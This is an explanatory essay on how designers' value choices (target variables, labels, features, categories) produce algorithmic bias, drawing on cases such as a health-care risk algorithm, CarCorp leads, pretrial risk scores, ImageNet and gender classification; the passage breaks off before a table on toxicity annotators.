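# How designers' value choices enter algorithmic systems and produce bias, and what larger data samples do to it

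## What a value choice is, and what bias means

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to put some people at a systematic disadvantage without good justification. Researchers and journalists have reported it in software that screens job applicants, recognises faces, estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending and, in Britain in 2020, set school-leaving grades. Before such software learns from any data, its builders decide what it should predict, whose records it will learn from and which mistakes matter most. Many of these decisions favour some people over others, though much of the discussion traces bias to the data.

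Two types of system come up often. A classifier assigns people or things to categories, often by comparing a predicted probability with a threshold. A recommender scores items, such as films or news stories, and orders them for a user.

Suppose a bank wants a classifier that picks out the loan applicants who are likely to default. Its builder has to settle at least six matters:

1. Which outcome to predict. The bank would like to know who is a good borrower, and no file contains that. The builder picks a recorded outcome instead, the target variable: one missed payment in the first year, perhaps, or a loan written off within five.
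2. Whose data to use. Past borrowers are the obvious source, though the bank never learned what the people it turned away would have done.
3. Which features to include, a feature being a piece of information about a case that the system uses to make its prediction. Income and debts are likely candidates. Postcode is a more awkward one.
4. What each error costs. Refusing someone who would have repaid hurts that person; lending to someone who defaults hurts the bank. Giving the two errors equal weight is also a way of pricing them.
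5. Where to put the threshold. The model's output is a probability of default, and somebody has to say whether refusal starts at 10% or at 20%.
6. How the bank will use the result. It might refuse people automatically, or pass doubtful cases to a loan officer, or (once another department hears about the score) set interest rates with it.

The builder of a film recommender faces much the same choices. They must decide whether success means a click, an hour watched or a good rating, how much room to give films that few people have seen, and how viewers can express a preference. Netflix, for example, replaced its five-star ratings with "likes". Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) note in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* that this change affects how the system represents viewers and so what it recommends to them.

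A value choice is a design decision that evidence alone does not settle and that favors some people or outcomes over others. The bank's threshold is a clear example. The bank can use its records to estimate how many defaulters a 10% cut-off would catch and how many good borrowers it would turn away, but not to settle how many good borrowers it is worth turning away to avoid one default. Philosophers of science make a similar general argument that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Choosing between two programming languages that give identical predictions is not a value choice, because it leaves no applicant better or worse off.

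A builder who leaves out postcode to spare applicants from poor districts is making a deliberate value choice. Keeping the 50% threshold that came with the software also favours some applicants over others, but the builder probably doesn't notice. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, say that values can enter a technology intentionally or unintentionally. Not noticing is not in itself an excuse. The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, from negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have seen. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, applies that distinction to designers and warns that people arguing about algorithmic bias often confuse the question of where in a system the bias sits with the question of who is to blame for it.

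### Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds

The idea that a technical object can favour some people over others predates machine learning. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that artefacts can have politics in two ways. People may design a technology to settle a political issue, as the bank would if it built its classifier to exclude one neighbourhood. Or a technology may, without anyone intending it, require or be most compatible with a particular political arrangement, as a credit score might if it worked only where one central body held files on everybody.

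In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair when it denies people a good or assigns them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 workshop report, Friedman, Brok and colleagues explain that a systematic error with no unfair result is therefore not bias, and neither is an unfair outcome that happens only occasionally and by accident.

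Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by where it comes from:

- Preexisting bias has its roots in institutions, practices and attitudes that usually predate the system, including the attitudes of the client or the designer. It can enter in spite of the best intentions.
- Technical bias comes from the way designers resolve technical problems, for instance when they force something qualitative into numbers. The workshop report's example is punch-card voting, where the layout of the machine and its long written instructions led less-educated voters to spoil their own ballots more often.
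- Emergent bias appears only in use, typically when the users or their values differ from those the designers had in mind. American educational software that rewards competitive play may put pupils at a disadvantage if they come from a culture that prizes cooperation.

The scheme is still the usual starting point, but some real cases fall under more than one of its categories. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a phone app that detected potholes as people drove and reported them to the office that allocated road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so their roads generated more reports. This bias was preexisting, because the inequality predated the app. It was also technical, because the app depended on sensors found only in certain phones, and emergent, because the designers had expected different users from the ones they got.

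### Suresh and Guttag's stages

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, sort problems by the stage of development at which they arise, which makes them easier to act on. They name seven sources of harm, and the bank could encounter any of them.

Three kinds of bias concern the data. Historical bias is present even in perfectly measured data, because the world they describe was already unjust. For example, earlier lenders may have charged one group higher rates, causing more of its members to default. Representation bias arises when the sample contains too few people from some group for the model to work well on them. Measurement bias arises when features or labels are poor proxies for what they are meant to measure, or are better proxies in one group than in another.

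The other four sources arise once building has begun. Aggregation bias occurs when one model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things. For example, irregular income may be a sign of trouble for a salaried employee but not for a farmer. Learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen differences in performance, such as an objective that rewards only overall accuracy. Evaluation bias comes from testing on people unlike those the system will serve. Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem the builders solved and the way an institution uses the result, as when the bank sets interest rates with a score meant for approvals. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), listed six sources and did not include learning bias, which places the fault in the training procedure.

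### Two senses of "bias"

All of this concerns unfair bias: a systematic disadvantage to some people that lacks a good justification. Statisticians use the same word without any reproach. Statistical bias is the part of an estimate's error that points the same way each time and does not shrink as the sample grows. Stinson imagines a survey whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a notice board, so that mostly tall people sign up. If the organisers want to know the average height, ten times as many signatures will only make them more certain of a figure that is too high. Variance, the part of the error that comes from the chance make-up of the sample, does shrink. (Stinson's own term, "estimator bias", covers the whole gap between one sample's average and the population's, and so lumps the two parts together.)

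A system can have either kind of bias without the other. If the bank's model overstates everyone's risk of default by exactly two percentage points, it is statistically biased, but the bank can cancel the effect by raising the threshold two points. Drawing on earlier work by Whittlestone and colleagues, Arriagada-Bruneau (2026) notes in *Bias in the Machine* that a dataset may be a faithful sample of the population and still carry prejudice against some of the people in it.

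The claim that more data removes bias therefore has more than one meaning. More data of the same kind does not, by definition, remove statistical bias. Whether more data removes unfair bias depends on the source of the bias, as Suresh and Guttag show with two invented cases. In one, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. In the other, her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable for a job. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates and the new labels come from the same sort of rater.

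They also put the reason in symbols. A sampling function *s* picks *n* people from a population of *N*. Two more functions convert what the builder wants to know about those people into recorded data. The function *r* produces the features and *t* produces the label, so that "would repay" becomes "missed no payment". Collecting more data changes only *s*. Every new record still passes through *r* and *t*, so a fault in either affects the new records too. For this reason, Suresh and Guttag expect extra data to do little about measurement or historical bias, although they allow that deliberately over-sampling some cases might offset historical bias.

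### Counting errors

To measure a disadvantage, one has to count mistakes. Suppose the bank lends to every applicant for a trial period and records the classifier's predictions without acting on them. It then learns the true outcome even for applicants the classifier flagged as likely to default. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulted | 200 | 400 |
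| – flagged | 120 | 340 |
| – missed | 80 | 60 |
| Repaid | 800 | 600 |
| – flagged | 40 | 60 |
| – not flagged | 760 | 540 |
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 15% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome, here default, occurs. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier flags: 40 of the 800 who repaid in group A and 60 of the 600 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier misses, which is 80 of the 200 who defaulted in group A and 60 of the 400 in group B. (In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, "positive" means approval, so the two names are swapped.) A group gap is the difference between two groups on a stated measure. The false positive rate is 5% in group A and 10% in group B, a gap of five percentage points, so a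 borrower who repays is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group B as in group A.

The measure has to be stated because the gap depends on it. The classifier is right about 880 people in each group, so the gap in accuracy is zero. Simon and colleagues recount a real dispute of this kind. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the tool was about equally accurate for both.

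A gap is unfair bias only if there is no good justification for it. Arriagada-Bruneau complains that much technical work skips checking for a justification and counts a system as fair once some statistical difference reaches zero, without considering who had a say in the decision or whether the institution behind it treats people justly.

### Can an algorithm be biased, or only its data?

In June 2020 a picture spread on Twitter showing that a program for sharpening photographs had turned a blurred but recognisable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the program had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same program would make everyone look African if its makers trained it on pictures from Senegal. A bitter public argument followed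 between LeCun and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team.

Stinson thinks part of the trouble is the word "algorithm". The idea that an algorithm could be biased sounds silly if the word means a piece of pure mathematics, but bias is obviously possible if it means a whole automated system at work in a police force or a company. Stinson uses a meaning in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and takes alphabetical order as an example. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes by surname and then ran short of teachers. Pupils at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons, and the overwhelming majority of those whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Nothing in the data needed correcting. Someone on LeCun's side could fairly answer that the teacher shortage caused the harm and the sorting rule only determined which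 pupils it affected.

Ghadiri and colleagues, whose work Stinson describes, provide a cleaner case. The *k*-means algorithm divides data points into *k* clusters so that the total distance from the points to their cluster centres is as small as possible. Suppose the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and the algorithm has to find two clusters. It places both centres inside the large group because that reduces the total distance most, which leaves the small group far from either centre. When Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective, each group got a centre. The data were the same both times, so the difference can only have come from the objective.

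Stinson's most consequential example is the algorithm used to adjust British pupils' grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced the cancellation of final exams. It matched grades to each school's past results, so if a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, the model could not award one, whatever the pupil's own record. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Every school's results were already in the dataset, and more detail about earlier pupils would not have let a gifted pupil get a grade above the school's past best. The data were arguably at fault too, since past results reflect class differences between schools.

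In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) argues, partly on practical grounds, against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. To repair a dataset, developers must know in advance which attributes lead to harm and must have complete, reliable labels for them, but they seldom have either. Changing the design of the model can be less work. Hooker lists the length of training among the design choices that matter, along with the use of differential privacy, a technique that stops a model from revealing too much about any one person in its training data. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments showing that differentially private training weakens the influence of underrepresented examples, and the model then performs worse on them. Shrinking a model to save memory has a similar effect, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it learned about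 the most frequent features.

These experiments refute the claim that only data can cause bias, but they do not rule out data as a cause. The groups that lose out are the ones with few examples, and Suresh and Guttag accept that a more even sample could help prevent the harm. In a study of grant recommendations that Arriagada-Bruneau reports, Degelin and colleagues found that bias against Black lead researchers persisted even after the data had equal numbers from each group and no explicit markers of identity. This result is harder to reconcile with LeCun's view.

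LeCun may well have been right about the photograph. But somebody also made a design decision when they chose to train the program on a collection of mostly white faces, even though it would be used on everyone.

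## Choosing the outcome to predict and the information to use

An employer who wants software to find good salespeople has to settle for a measure already on record, such as sales figures, just as the bank did when it wanted good borrowers. "Good" then comes to mean "likely to sell a lot". Passi and Barocas (2019) use this example in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* to explain problem formulation, the work of turning a vague aim into a target variable.

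The employer's choice can disadvantage a group even if the model predicts sales very well. Men's figures may be higher, for example, because managers gave them the better sales territories. Records can also be less accurate for one group than another, as arrest records are when police watch some districts more closely. Sometimes the available features predict the outcome less well for some people.

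Some prediction targets are controversial from the start. American universities practise "financial-aid leveraging", predicting how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship that would cover one poor student's tuition into four smaller ones for wealthier applicants, who pay the rest of their fees and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. People can object to this target without looking at the model, but most targets come about less openly.

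### How a car-finance company arrived at a credit score of 500

For six months in 2017, one of the two researchers worked in the data science team of a large American e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to car dealers as "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying.

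At first, staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team eventually decided that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so for a short time the task was to predict which dealer would finance which person.

| Target | Who proposed it | What stood in the way |
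|---|---|---|
| Which dealer will finance this person | Business team | Few dealers shared their approval decisions, and the data scientists said they could not do without them |
| The person's credit-score range | Business team | CarCorp had ranges for only about a tenth of its leads, and its suppliers drew the ranges differently |
| Whether the score is above 500 | Business analysts, from market research and word of mouth | Too many people fell in the 476–525 range, and the model did little better than a coin flip |

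US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. The project's data scientist tried free tax statistics by zip code, but they did not help. Experian, a credit bureau, sold richer data, but the team could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and decided not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

By then "quality" had come to mean first "a dealer could finance this person", then "a dealer would approve this person", and finally "credit score above 500". Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each step was a sensible response to a shortage of data, but each changed who could benefit. When the task was to match people with dealers, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching one. The 500 rule would have excluded everyone below that score, including people like those some dealers had financed before.

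The first version could also have been unfair, because a model trained on dealers' past approvals would have repeated any prejudice in them, whereas a cut-off might have sent dealers customers they usually ignored. Which version is preferable depends on whether one cares more about each person's chance of a loan or about changing dealers' habits, and collecting more lead data would not settle that choice.

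The team never discussed fairness, though someone could have raised it when the business team defined quality, when the analysts suggested 500, or when the team weighed the cost of Experian's data. In practice, the available data, the law and the budget determined these choices. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) had already warned in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* that teams make many of these decisions quickly, before they know whether a project will work, and rarely revisit them.

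CarCorp's model failed before it could affect anyone, so the case shows how people choose a target but not what harm the choice does. It is also only one project, though the researchers saw much the same in other projects at the company.

Even people who are looking for ethical problems find this step hard. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a class of 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, who had just heard a lecture on how design choices cause harm. In the group that picked organ transplants, some students wanted to predict who *should* receive an organ and others who *would* receive one at a given hospital. Records of past transplants show only who received an organ.

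### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and care from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need the extra care most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained a widely used tool's scores, inputs and target, along with data on the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely see all of these. The sample, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, consisted mainly of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and excluded race. Patients above the 97th percentile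 of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their doctor for a decision.

At any given score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

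The cause was the target variable. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed a problem. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

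Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty explains part of the difference, since even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work. Patients' trust in doctors and doctors' treatment of patients probably explain some of the rest. In one trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

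This is label bias, a systematic difference between the proxy label (spending) and the true outcome (need). *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes label bias as especially troublesome when, as here, the measurement error is correlated with membership of a protected group. Predicting spending more accurately would not remove the bias, and neither would more training records. As a hypothetical example, if hospitals spent $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, a perfect forecast of $8,000 would mean four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient.

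Obermeyer and colleagues' test for bias can be written in one line. With *R* for the score and *Y* for the outcome of interest, a score is unbiased if

E[*Y* | *R*, white] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black],

that is, if people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. With spending as *Y* the two sides are nearly equal. With illness as *Y* they are far apart. Routine testing would not reveal this, because, as Passi and Barocas point out, the test records usually get their labels from the same process as the training records.

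#### What a different label did

The developers had reasons for predicting spending. Insurance claims record it precisely, the programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. If a hospital's goal is to reduce its bills, perhaps spending is the outcome it actually wants to predict and there is no label bias.

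Obermeyer and colleagues answer that the programmes prevent medical crises but increase spending on things like primary care, so they do not reduce spending across the board. This suggests at least two other targets for prediction: the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, or illness itself. The researchers trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again excluding race, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

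| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models trained on total costs, avoidable costs and illness differed far less in accuracy than in which patients they picked. Even a hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies should have predicted avoidable costs instead of total costs, which would have raised the Black share of its top group by half. The model trained on illness identified patients with almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total costs did, and the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high.

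Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing randomly among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, but kept the sample, the features and the training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, they changed *t*, the function that produces the label, and kept the sampling function *s*.

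Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias is fixable, and here it largely was, because the hospital already held diagnoses and test results. But a count of diagnosed conditions is still a proxy for illness. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the count probably misses some illness among people who get less care, and 7,758 may understate the remaining bias.

How designers measure an outcome can matter as much as which outcome they choose. Black and colleagues report a study of tax audits that compared predicting how much tax a person had misreported with predicting whether the amount passed a certain limit. Both are measures of tax evasion, but the choice between them greatly changed whom the model selected for audit.

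### When extra information makes predictions worse

Often a builder has only the proxy label. The usual advice is then to include every available feature, on the assumption that the useless ones won't affect the model's predictions. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko sums up this "kitchen sink" approach as "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible."

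Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the advice can fail when the label is biased. Their main example is the risk score that American judges consult when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. Judges want to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the models are trained on later arrests.

Two people may have the same number of past arrests when only one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences, because more police make each offence more likely to end in an arrest. That person is therefore *less* likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again because the police are still there. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will raise this person's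 score when it should lower it.

#### The theorem and its corollary

Call the true outcome *Y* (future offending) and the proxy *Y′* (future arrest). *X* stands for the features already in the model and *Z* for the one under consideration. Let *S*, the simple prediction, be the average of *Y′* among people with the same *X*, and let *C*, the complex prediction, be its average among people with the same *X* and *Z*. The theorem gives the difference between their mean squared errors on the true outcome:

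E[(*C* − *Y*)²] − E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = { E[Var(*Y′* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y′* | *X*, *Z*)] } − 2 E[Cov(*C*, *Y* | *X*)]

If the result is positive, adding *Z* has made predictions of the true outcome worse. The part in curly brackets is the amount by which *Z* improves predictions of the proxy, and it is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among people with the same *X*, a higher complex prediction goes with a higher true outcome. If a higher prediction goes with a lower true outcome on average, or the two are unrelated, the right-hand side is zero or more and the simple model is at least as good. The simple model is strictly better unless the two models always give the same prediction.

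The corollary applies this to a single feature, *Z*, that enters the prediction linearly. Leaving *Z* out improves predictions of the truth if, among people with the same *X*, its correlations with the proxy and the truth have opposite signs, or if it correlates with the proxy but not with the truth.

Both *S* and *C* are exact averages, which a real model could reach only with unlimited data. The damage therefore does not come from overfitting to a small sample, and collecting more arrest records would not undo it.

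Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work the example with a small model in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Four numbers describe it:

- α is the direct effect of neighbourhood on arrests.
- β is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour.
- γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests.
- δ measures how far a person's behaviour persists over time for reasons other than neighbourhood.

They set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and vary β. When β is 0, neighbourhood does not affect behaviour, and their formulas give these covariances among people with the same past arrests:

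- neighbourhood and future arrest: α(1 − α² − γ²δ) = 0.4 × 0.776 ≈ +0.31
- neighbourhood and future behaviour: −αγδ = −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.064

The signs are opposite, so the corollary applies. Adding neighbourhood reduces the mean squared error on arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but increases the error on behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14. Giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 1. A developer who looked only at arrests would see a clear improvement, even though the model now predicts behaviour less accurately than the average score does.

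The corollary also covers only some of the cases in which the simple model does better. With these settings, the signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09, but the simple model does better until β reaches about 0.38. Between those values, the model trained on arrests gives neighbourhood the right sign but far too much weight.

Extra features do not hurt on average if the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to any of the features, so the usual advice still holds in that case. They can hurt when the proxy's errors follow a pattern that a model can learn from the features.

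#### Health care again, and features that reveal a group

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also reanalysed the hospital data, using a synthetic copy that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. The complex model used 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the simple model used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. Whatever the programme's size, the simple model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

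Even with the wrong label, dropping predictors made the selection more accurate and more equal. But the researchers removed 22 of them at once, so the comparison does not show which ones had made the selection worse. One of the 22 was race, which the commercial algorithm had never used.

In experiments on benchmark datasets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds that label bias does the most harm where the other features reveal well which group a person belongs to. In those datasets, the gap between groups widened steeply as label bias increased. Where the features revealed little, as in a set of US census records and the COMPAS data, even the maximum amount of label bias made no significant difference. A model can hardly learn to treat two groups differently if it cannot tell them apart, so removing features that correlate with the group can help.

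*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reaches a similar result for software that scores written applications. If past scores favoured men, a model that predicts those scores perfectly will rate an application higher when only the name and pronouns are changed from a woman's to a man's. The gap is larger when the model's representation of the text reveals gender more clearly. According to the paper, such a gap can appear even when the training scores were unbiased, so repairing the label, as the hospital researchers did, may not be enough.

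### When nobody can observe the true outcome

Applying the corollary requires two correlations, but a court's records provide only one, because they include arrests and neighbourhoods but not unreported offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues accept that the sign of the missing correlation usually has to come from unverifiable assumptions.

The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, with real data on who was arrested again. They had to simulate future offences, using a formula in which a number, ρ, set how offending related to neighbourhood among people of the same age and arrest record. The model without neighbourhood was better at telling future offenders from the rest when ρ was negative, and the model with neighbourhood was better when ρ was clearly positive. Someone who believes that people arrested in heavily policed districts offend more than others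 with the same record can therefore accept all of the mathematics and still keep neighbourhood in the model.

That objection is sound, but it also applies to keeping the feature. Anyone who adds neighbourhood to a model of arrests is assuming that errors in arrest records are largely unrelated to neighbourhood, and there is evidence against this. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that some neighbourhoods got more tickets for the same amount of speeding. Because these studies concern arrests and tickets, they don't settle how neighbourhood relates to future behaviour, but they give reason to doubt that including every available feature is a neutral default.

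Builders can narrow the uncertainty, most directly by measuring the true outcome for a small part of the population. Even a sample too small to train a model may be large enough to show which of two models does better, so a little data on the true outcome can be more useful than a lot of data on the proxy. Failing that, builders can simulate the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions, as with ρ, and see whether the choice of features changes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also advise particular caution with features that have no direct bearing on the risk. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose criteria for label bias based on causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what, although someone still has to decide which causal links to include.

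Even when a feature helps predict the true outcome, designers may still have to decide whether to use it. Black and colleagues mention the question of whether a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of failing to appear in court may count access to a telephone. Phone access might well improve the prediction, but whether a court should hold the lack of a phone against someone is a value choice.

They also describe what happened when outsiders tried to change the features of a lending model already in use. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, was concerned that the lender Upstart used information about applicants' education, such as the name of their college. In 2020 the two agreed to an investigation by the law firm Relman Colfax, which found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. The investigators ruled out methods that use race to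 adjust a model, apparently because of the legal risk, and tried one combination of features after another. They found a less discriminatory model that predicted somewhat less well, but by the time they finished, Upstart had updated the original.

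## Choosing whom the data cover and how they are labelled

The hospital and the lender Upstart worked from records they already held. Developers of image and language systems usually have to collect data from the web and pay people to label it. The developers decide which labels to use, who applies them and what to discard.

### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet, first presented in 2009, is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University began in the 1980s. They searched the web for pictures to match each noun and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. A worker saw one noun, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched.

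This labelling method works well enough for nouns such as "Burmese cat", but WordNet also has nouns for people, and ImageNet included 2,832 of them. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure", a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". A worker who thought that no photograph could show a snob could only leave the pictures unclicked, with no way to record the objection.

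Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), members of the ImageNet team, note in their review *Towards Fairer Datasets* that people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether something is in a picture. Search engines also distort the data by returning the most distinctive pictures. A search for Bahamians brings up people in traditional costume, so the costume ends up defining the category.

The team asked 12 graduate students to flag every category that was offensive or could offend if misapplied. They flagged 1,593. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context, and whether the other 1,155 were offensive depended on context. Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the 1,239 unflagged categories brought an image to mind, from 1 to 5. Only 158 averaged 4 or more, and in 2021 ImageNet removed the rest from its public download.

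However, a label can be easy to imagine without being visible in a photograph. Raters gave "daughter" a perfect 5, perhaps because those who have a daughter can picture her at once. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, object that labels such as "stranger" describe a relation between people, which a picture of one person cannot show. They also found that the surviving category "rapper" contained only pictures of Black men.

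A classifier's accuracy also doesn't show whether a category makes sense. When Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 of the inoffensive categories, it was right 55.9% of the time overall but 89% of the time on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many pictures in that category showed old artefacts, which are easy to tell from people.

It is hard to know how far the insulting labels spread. Most research has used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). But many developers train on the full collection first. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 such models in a popular software library and found that only one used the cleaned version, although 20 dated from after the clean-up.

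### Two genders

Commercial face analysis, by contrast, uses too few gender categories. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial services and tested five of them on 2,450 Instagram photographs of people who had stated their own gender. The services that classified faces did consistently worse on transgender people, and none could classify anyone as non-binary.

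If a service can label people only "male" or "female", a better model might correct the error of labelling a trans man "female", because the right label is available. But the service will mislabel every non-binary person, whatever its training data. Adding a million photographs of non-binary people would not help, because the developer would still have to label each one male or female. A test set with the same two labels would not reveal the problem. Even *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's well-known 2018 audit, sorted faces into two genders.

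Adding a third gender category does not necessarily help, because it can give the same label to cases where the gender cannot be determined and cases that are neither male nor female. In *Demographic Attributes*, the company Hive offers the label "other_gender" for both faces of indistinguishable gender and faces that are not human. When Yang and colleagues had workers record the gender of people in ImageNet, they offered "Unsure" for both unclear pictures and people with diverse gender expression.

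Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers that its male-or-female predictions are based on appearance and should not be used to determine anyone's gender identity. It recommends them for overall statistics, such as the percentage of users who are female. The warning about individuals is sensible, but statistics built from two categories will still count no one as non-binary. Microsoft went further, announcing in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that from June 2022 new customers could no longer use its face service to detect gender. It cited the risk of stereotyping and discrimination.

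*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) treats gender as a matter of self-identification and criticises earlier technical fixes for neglecting the relationship between the system and the person it classifies. If gender is a matter of self-identification, even a careful outside annotator is the wrong source for a gender label.

The two categories also affect tasks that have nothing to do with gender. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) reports that models that assign general descriptive labels to pictures also treated gender as binary. The label "Sexy" went only to pictures that the gender classifiers had marked as female.

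### Whose judgement becomes the label

Social media companies find "toxic" posts, meaning hateful, abusive or offensive ones, with classifiers trained on posts that paid annotators have rated. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how these ratings vary with the annotators' identities and beliefs.

In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone. The annotators then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. "Racist beliefs" here means a score on an established questionnaire covering denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A dash means the researchers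 found no significant association.

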